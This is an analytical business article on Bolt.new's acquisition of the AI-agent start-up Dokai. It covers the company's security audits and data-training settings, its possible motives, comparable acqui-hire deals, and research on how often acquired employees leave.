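Franzen concludes that OpenClaw can now address earlier concerns about its security, "but not necessarily by default". A company that installs version 2.0 without changing the settings can still end up running an agent with far too much access. Bolt.new's connectors have a similar weakness because all their tools are on by default.

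### Bolt.new's own safeguards

Most of the protections Bolt.new has published concern the applications its customers build. Since 2025 it has checked each site for security problems when the customer publishes it. In 2026 it added an audit of the whole project, covering its code and database, which customers on paid plans can start from the Publish menu. According to Bolt.new, the audit fixes most of the problems it finds and lists anything the customer has to do. Bolt.new also says the audit uses none of the customer's tokens, which gives customers less reason to skip it.

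Bolt.new promotes the audit with the claim that AI-written code fails security checks 45 percent of the time, whichever model writes it. The figure almost certainly comes from a result published in July 2025 by Veracode, a company that sells security testing for code. Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 short programming tasks that could each be solved with secure or insecure code, and 45 percent of the solutions contained a known type of security flaw.

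The 45 percent figure applies only to code that involves such a choice, and most code doesn't. A whole application may contain dozens of these choices, so its chance of having at least one flaw could be well above 45 percent. The models in Veracode's report were also about a year old when Bolt.new made its claim, so the rate may differ for some models now in use. Veracode and Bolt.new both sell a remedy for the problem. Still, a free audit is worth running whatever the exact rate is, because a sales manager who can't read code has no other easy way to find a flaw.

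On 30 October 2026 Bolt.new made new database tables private by default, so an application now needs explicit permission to read or change them. If the agent doesn't set the permissions for the renewals page, the sales team will see an error message, which is much better than strangers seeing the contracts. The manager can then ask Bolt.new to fix the permissions, but has to trust the agent not to allow more access than the page needs. Databases created before the change keep their old settings, so an early application may need a separate check.

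Other settings let a company's administrators block connections to outside services such as GitHub and Supabase, and require every site the team publishes to be private. New databases also reject passwords that have appeared in known data breaches.

None of these measures would catch a wrong headcount in a CRM. The audit looks for ways an outsider could break into an application, but an agent that updates customer records already has permission to change them. For Dokai's kind of work, customers would need approvals, a log of every change and a way to restore old values. The purchase announcement mentions none of these, although Bolt.new may add them when it releases the features.

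Large customers will also want to know whether Bolt.new trains models on their data. Its model-training setting covers anything a user creates or submits on or after 7 October 2026. Users can switch it off at any time without losing plan features.

For the sales manager with the renewals page, this could include the spreadsheet of contracts attached to the chat. A manager in Chicago would have to switch the setting off to keep the spreadsheet out, while in Paris it is off by default. Each user controls the setting in their own account, so a company with 200 users should find out whether its contract already rules out training or whether it must rely on 200 people to change a setting.

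## Why buy a start-up rather than build, and what has come of the deal?

Bolt.new already built its own agents and had raised about $135 million, so it could probably have written an orchestration layer without buying a company. Simons said Bolt.new wanted the Dokai team for its experience. "Enterprise buyers don't care whether an agent demos well," he said in the statement quoted by Lagonsin, adding that the team's work inside customers' systems was "why we wanted them building with us".

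An agent that works in a supervised demo can fail in daily use. A password may expire, or an administrator may make a new CRM field compulsory, causing every update to fail until somebody notices. Engineers learn which of these faults matter mostly by running agents for customers. The announcement doesn't say how many customers Dokai had or how long its agents worked for them, so outsiders can't tell how much of this experience Bolt.new bought.

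Patia talked more about a larger market than about experience. Dokai had applied plain-language instructions to sales work, and Patia said Bolt.new offered "the biggest canvas there is: software itself". Neither statement mentioned selling to sales teams.

### Hiring, building, licensing or partnering

In early 2026, Simons told Asplund, "We've capped our headcount." He wanted Bolt.new to have more agents than people, in marketing and sales as well as engineering. Hiring specialists one at a time would have conflicted with that policy, but buying Dokai also added people. Bolt.new may have had room under the cap, made an exception or dropped the policy by October.

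A company without a cap can still have good reasons to buy a whole team. Kim (2020) points out in *Organizational Mismatch* that the members of a start-up already know how to work together, and that an outsider can't easily tell which of them did the important work. A buyer who takes on the whole team gets those people without having to identify them.

Building an orchestration layer would have taken time. Simons told Asplund that Bolt.new spent six to nine months automating how it reads a new customer's code and design system. Its staff first did this by hand, customer by customer, then wrote tools and trained models to do it. If the orchestration layer took as long, a project started in October 2026 would finish between April and July 2027.

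Building agents itself would also have taken Bolt.new outside its specialty. Its WebContainers run in a browser tab, which stops working when the employee shuts the laptop, so an agent that updates a CRM overnight has to run on a server. According to Simons, WebContainers spare the company a "multimillion-dollar-a-month cost", and long-running agents would bring some of that cost back. Buying Dokai doesn't avoid the expense, but it brings in engineers who have presumably dealt with it before.

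On 17 November, Bolt.new's competitor Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026). Bolt.new wants Dokai's technology partly to support longer builds. In 2025, the start-up lawyer Lindsey Mignano had already noticed more deals that combined buying a company's assets with hiring its staff, and attributed the increase partly to a rush to market, especially in AI, according to CryptoRank (2025).

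Bolt.new could have licensed an orchestration layer, as it pays Anthropic for the Claude models that do the reasoning and write the code. Licensing would have been quicker than building one but would have left Bolt.new with even less technology of its own. Simons described the company to Asplund as "an AI wrapper like all the others", whose value lies in the interface, the context and the services it gives the agent. Orchestration is a major part of that value.

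The cheapest option was a partnership. Bolt.new has one with Microsoft that includes integration with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. A similar arrangement with Dokai could have let applications built in Bolt.new use Dokai's agents for sales research, and either side could have ended it later. But Dokai could still have worked with Lovable or Replit, or sold itself to one of them.

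A buyer may care about that last possibility more than about the start-up itself. In the economic model in *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), two rivals can each buy a start-up from an unrelated market. One of them may buy mainly to keep the staff from the other, even if the purchase would lose money on its own. There is no public sign that anyone else wanted Dokai, but if there was a rival bidder, even a high price would be weak evidence of how useful Dokai was to Bolt.new.

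### People and technology, or a sales product?

Dokai's product was for sales teams, which made it an odd choice given Bolt.new's stated priorities. Earlier in the year of the purchase, Asplund asked Simons whether sales and marketing teams used Bolt.new, and he answered "a little bit". He said these teams usually discovered it after a product or engineering team had brought it in, and were "not the beachhead we're going after". He expected other companies to make tools better suited to them.

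Simons may have changed his mind. In the same interview, he said that everyone would one day manage a team of 50 agents, and that Bolt.new should serve one profession well before expanding to others. Sales could simply be the next one. But his example was a sales team using its agents to make product demos, which is work for an app builder. He did not mention prospect research or updating a CRM.

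The other explanation is that Bolt.new wanted Dokai's engineers and orchestration layer and had little interest in its sales product. In that case, Bolt.new would probably close the product or let it decline, the team would work on Bolt.new's own agents, and customers would mainly notice that large builds finished more often. For a serious move into sales software, Bolt.new would instead need ready-made prospect research and account tiering, built-in links to the main CRMs, and a price that made sense to a head of sales. It would also have good reason to keep Dokai's existing customers.

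Most of the evidence suggests that Bolt.new mainly wanted the engineers and the orchestration layer. The Dokai team joined the AI and machine learning organisation, with no mention of a new sales division. In mid-November, Bolt.new's homepage had no section for sales teams, although it linked to a page about building custom CRM software. It also listed Salesforce and HubSpot among the companies that trust its product. Both sell CRMs, and Salesforce has its own agents for sales work, so a Bolt.new sales product would compete with companies it advertises as users. Helping customers connect their applications to those CRMs would create much less conflict.

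The planned CRM connections fit either explanation, because the sales manager's renewals page needs live contracts from the CRM whether or not Bolt.new ever sells a sales agent. An agent that sorted accounts into tiers every Monday would be much stronger evidence of a move into sales software.

Bolt.new might also want to use Dokai's agents internally. Its staff is capped, yet it has to sell to large companies, and Simons wanted it to lead its field in using agents to run the business, including sales. Dokai's agents could research Bolt.new's potential customers, in which case outsiders would see no new product. Neither company has said it plans to do this.

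It is unknown what happened to Dokai's customers. Neither Lagonsin nor Bolt.new's short summary gives a closing date or offers them a replacement. Any company that used the product should check whether the agents are still running, since they had permission to change its CRM. If the service has ended, an administrator should cancel the agents' access and save the tiering rules before they disappear.

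### Other start-ups bought for their teams or technology

When the online database company Airtable bought Dopt in 2024, it was clearer what would happen to the team and the product. Dopt's software helped other companies introduce new users to their products. Dopt's team joined Airtable's AI group, and the service was due to close by 15 August, about two weeks after *Airtable's acquisition of Dopt for AI-enhanced user experiences* (Li, 2024) reported the deal.

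Ramp, a financial technology company, was just as open about wanting new staff when it bought Jolt AI, which made tools for programmers, in October 2025. Its engineering leader presented the deal as a way to recruit exceptional engineers, and the team was to work on Ramp's internal projects, according to TBPN Digest's *Ramp acquires Jolt AI to accelerate internal engineering productivity* (2025). Bolt.new would be doing something similar if it used Dokai's agents for its own sales.

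Cognition's purchase of Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, was closer to buying a product. On Friday 11 July 2025, news came out that Google had recruited several of Windsurf's top executives and researchers. Cognition still announced its purchase the following Monday, according to PYMNTS's *Cognition to Acquire Windsurf After Google Poaches Founders and Researchers*. The deal included Windsurf's product and intellectual property, which evidently kept much of their value without those people.

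A year later, Cognition bought Poke, an AI assistant that people text as they would a friend. The deal valued Poke in the low nine figures (above $100 million), according to TechCrunch's *Why Cognition bought Poke* (2026). Cognition wanted to bring Poke's conversational style to Devin. This is probably the best parallel to the Dokai deal, because Cognition hoped a method developed for one kind of work would improve a product for another. However, Poke's price is not evidence of Dokai's.

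Cognition took on Corridor, a security start-up, in the same month that Bolt.new bought Dokai. Corridor's founders wrote in *Corridor is Joining Cognition* (Cable and Ramaswami, 2026) that they would work on Devin Security. Cognition's president had been one of their earliest advisers, and they had worked with its security chief. No such connection between Dokai and Bolt.new is public.

| Deal | What the buyer mainly wanted | Announced plan |
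|---|---|---|
| Airtable and Dopt, 2024 | People | Join the AI group and close the service |
| Cognition and Windsurf, July 2025 | Product and intellectual property | Buy the company after Google hired some of its leaders |
| Ramp and Jolt AI, October 2025 | People | Work on Ramp's internal tools |
| Cognition and Poke, July 2026 | Conversational style | Bring it to Devin |
| Cognition and Corridor, October 2026 | Security expertise | Improve Devin Security |
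| Bolt.new and Dokai, October 2026 | Experience and orchestration technology | Build it into Bolt.new's platform |

(The middle column is a judgement based on the announcements and press reports.)

Cable and Ramaswami thank their customers but do not say whether Corridor's existing product will continue. Bolt.new's silence about Dokai's product is therefore not unusual and doesn't prove that the product has closed. In Airtable's deal, the buyer settled the question in one sentence.

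### Do acquired employees stay?

If Bolt.new bought Dokai mainly for its people, the purchase could lose much of its value when they leave. Kim, then at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used US Census records that link employees to employers to measure how often people leave after their start-up is bought. The study covers 3,700 high-tech start-ups under ten years old that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compares about 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the same year. Kim also matched the two groups by age, gender and earnings.

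In the first year after the purchase, 34 percent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 percent of similar regular hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, but a start-up's staff usually have no say when its founders and investors arrange a sale. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* quotes Kim as saying that people join start-ups because they want "a very entrepreneurial, scrappy organization". After the sale, they may end up in a large company with slow procedures.

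To test this, Kim looked at where each company's former employees had gone. Kim counted a start-up and its buyer as mismatched if people leaving the start-up had moved to other young companies more often than people leaving the buyer. In the first year, acquired employees in mismatched pairs were roughly 50 percent more likely to leave than those in better-matched ones. Among ordinary hires, a similar mismatch with their previous employer made almost no difference, as one would expect if they had known what kind of company they were joining.

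Bolt.new may be an easier place for Dokai's staff to settle than most of the buyers in the study. StackBlitz is itself a venture-backed company, less than ten years old, and Simons has kept it small. He told Asplund that it works remotely, unlike most AI start-ups, which may not suit the Dokai team if they liked sharing an office.

The averages are also hard to apply to such a small purchase. The start-ups in Kim's study contributed about 62 employees each, and Dokai probably had far fewer. If it had six employees besides the founders, two would leave in the first year at the average rate, compared with fewer than one of six ordinary hires. The chance that all six stay would be about 8 percent, against 46 percent for ordinary hires. In a team that small, one departure could remove most of the company's knowledge of one part of the software.

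The figures have other limits. Kim left founders and the first employees out of the main analysis, although including them did not change the results. The records don't show whether people resigned or lost their jobs. Mass dismissals are an unlikely explanation, though, because Kim excluded anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters and found that acquired employees who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left. The records also contain no job titles or contracts. The purchases took place long before companies began competing for people who can build AI agents, so the same employee would probably have more offers today.

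The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), reports that the gap is smaller when employees had worked at the start-up for longer, when the founders stay, and when the buyer runs the start-up as a separate unit. Dokai does poorly on the last condition because its team is joining an existing organisation. It probably also has few long-serving employees, because Patia still worked at Robinhood in early 2023, according to a *Working AI* interview, and seems likely to have founded Dokai after leaving.

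Founders also matter because losing them can lead other employees to leave. In *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, Kim and Kim studied start-ups whose founders had died early, because a death is less likely than a resignation to result from the company's own troubles. Other employees became significantly more likely to leave. The effect was weaker in younger and smaller start-ups, which is mildly reassuring for Dokai. Dokai's co-founders are also joining Bolt.new, according to Lagonsin, so the rest of the team has not lost them.

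Whether founders stay may depend on how the buyer uses the team. Karim, Özdemir and Boyacıoğlu (2023) found in *Acqui-hires* that buyers tend to keep a team together and give its founder a senior position when the team's know-how is disruptive, and to spread the team out when it isn't. Founders were more likely to leave early when the arrangement didn't suit the know-how. If Dokai's way of running agents is new to Bolt.new, splitting Dokai's engineers among existing projects would risk losing its founders.

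Buyers often pay acquired employees partly in shares that they earn over three or four years, with none in the first year, which can delay departures. In Kim's data, people in the top quarter of earners were especially likely to leave after a purchase, but only from the second year, perhaps because they waited for their first shares. If Bolt.new used the usual terms, the end of Dokai's first year under its new owner, in October 2027, will be a better test of the deal than the first few months.

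When a buyer and a start-up were mismatched, each earlier start-up purchase by the same buyer also lowered departures by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of around 60 percent. Bolt.new had made no purchases before Dokai, so it lacks that experience.

Departing employees can also become competitors. In Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*, Kim gives the example of Hybritech, a biotechnology company that the drug maker Lilly bought. Amylin, IDEC and Nanogen all had roots in Hybritech and went on to compete with Lilly. Dokai's engineers could set up a rival more easily, because an orchestration start-up needs far less money than a drug company.

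### What Bolt.new has released since October

According to Lagonsin, the features based on Dokai's technology, which link directly to CRMs and internal databases, were due "later in the autumn". Autumn ends on 21 December 2026, only ten weeks after the announcement. The company needed at least six months to automate its work with design systems, so the first features will probably be narrow or reuse software that Dokai already had.

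As of 23 November, Bolt.new had not credited anything in its release notes to Dokai. The changes since early October include better tools for building on a phone, a new billing service and private database tables. Users can also pin comments to a page's preview and send several of them to the agent in one prompt. That saves some typing, but a person still has to find each problem and decide what to send. None of the new features links an agent to a CRM.

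Six weeks without a release is weak evidence that the work is late. Bolt.new may be testing the functions privately with a few enterprise customers, and it would have no reason to list those tests in public notes. It could also have added some of Dokai's software to the Standard and Max agents without announcing it, and customers would notice only that long builds failed less often. But Bolt.new does sometimes publicise unfinished products. It announced its Forge agent as a research preview, though Forge was not aimed at large companies.

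When the functions appear, a useful test of whether they include Dokai's technology would be to give the agent 200 accounts in the evening, close the browser, and check in the morning whether it has finished them, recovered from any failures and listed the accounts that need a person. A new CRM connector alone wouldn't show this, because Bolt.new launched eight connectors earlier in the year without Dokai's technology.
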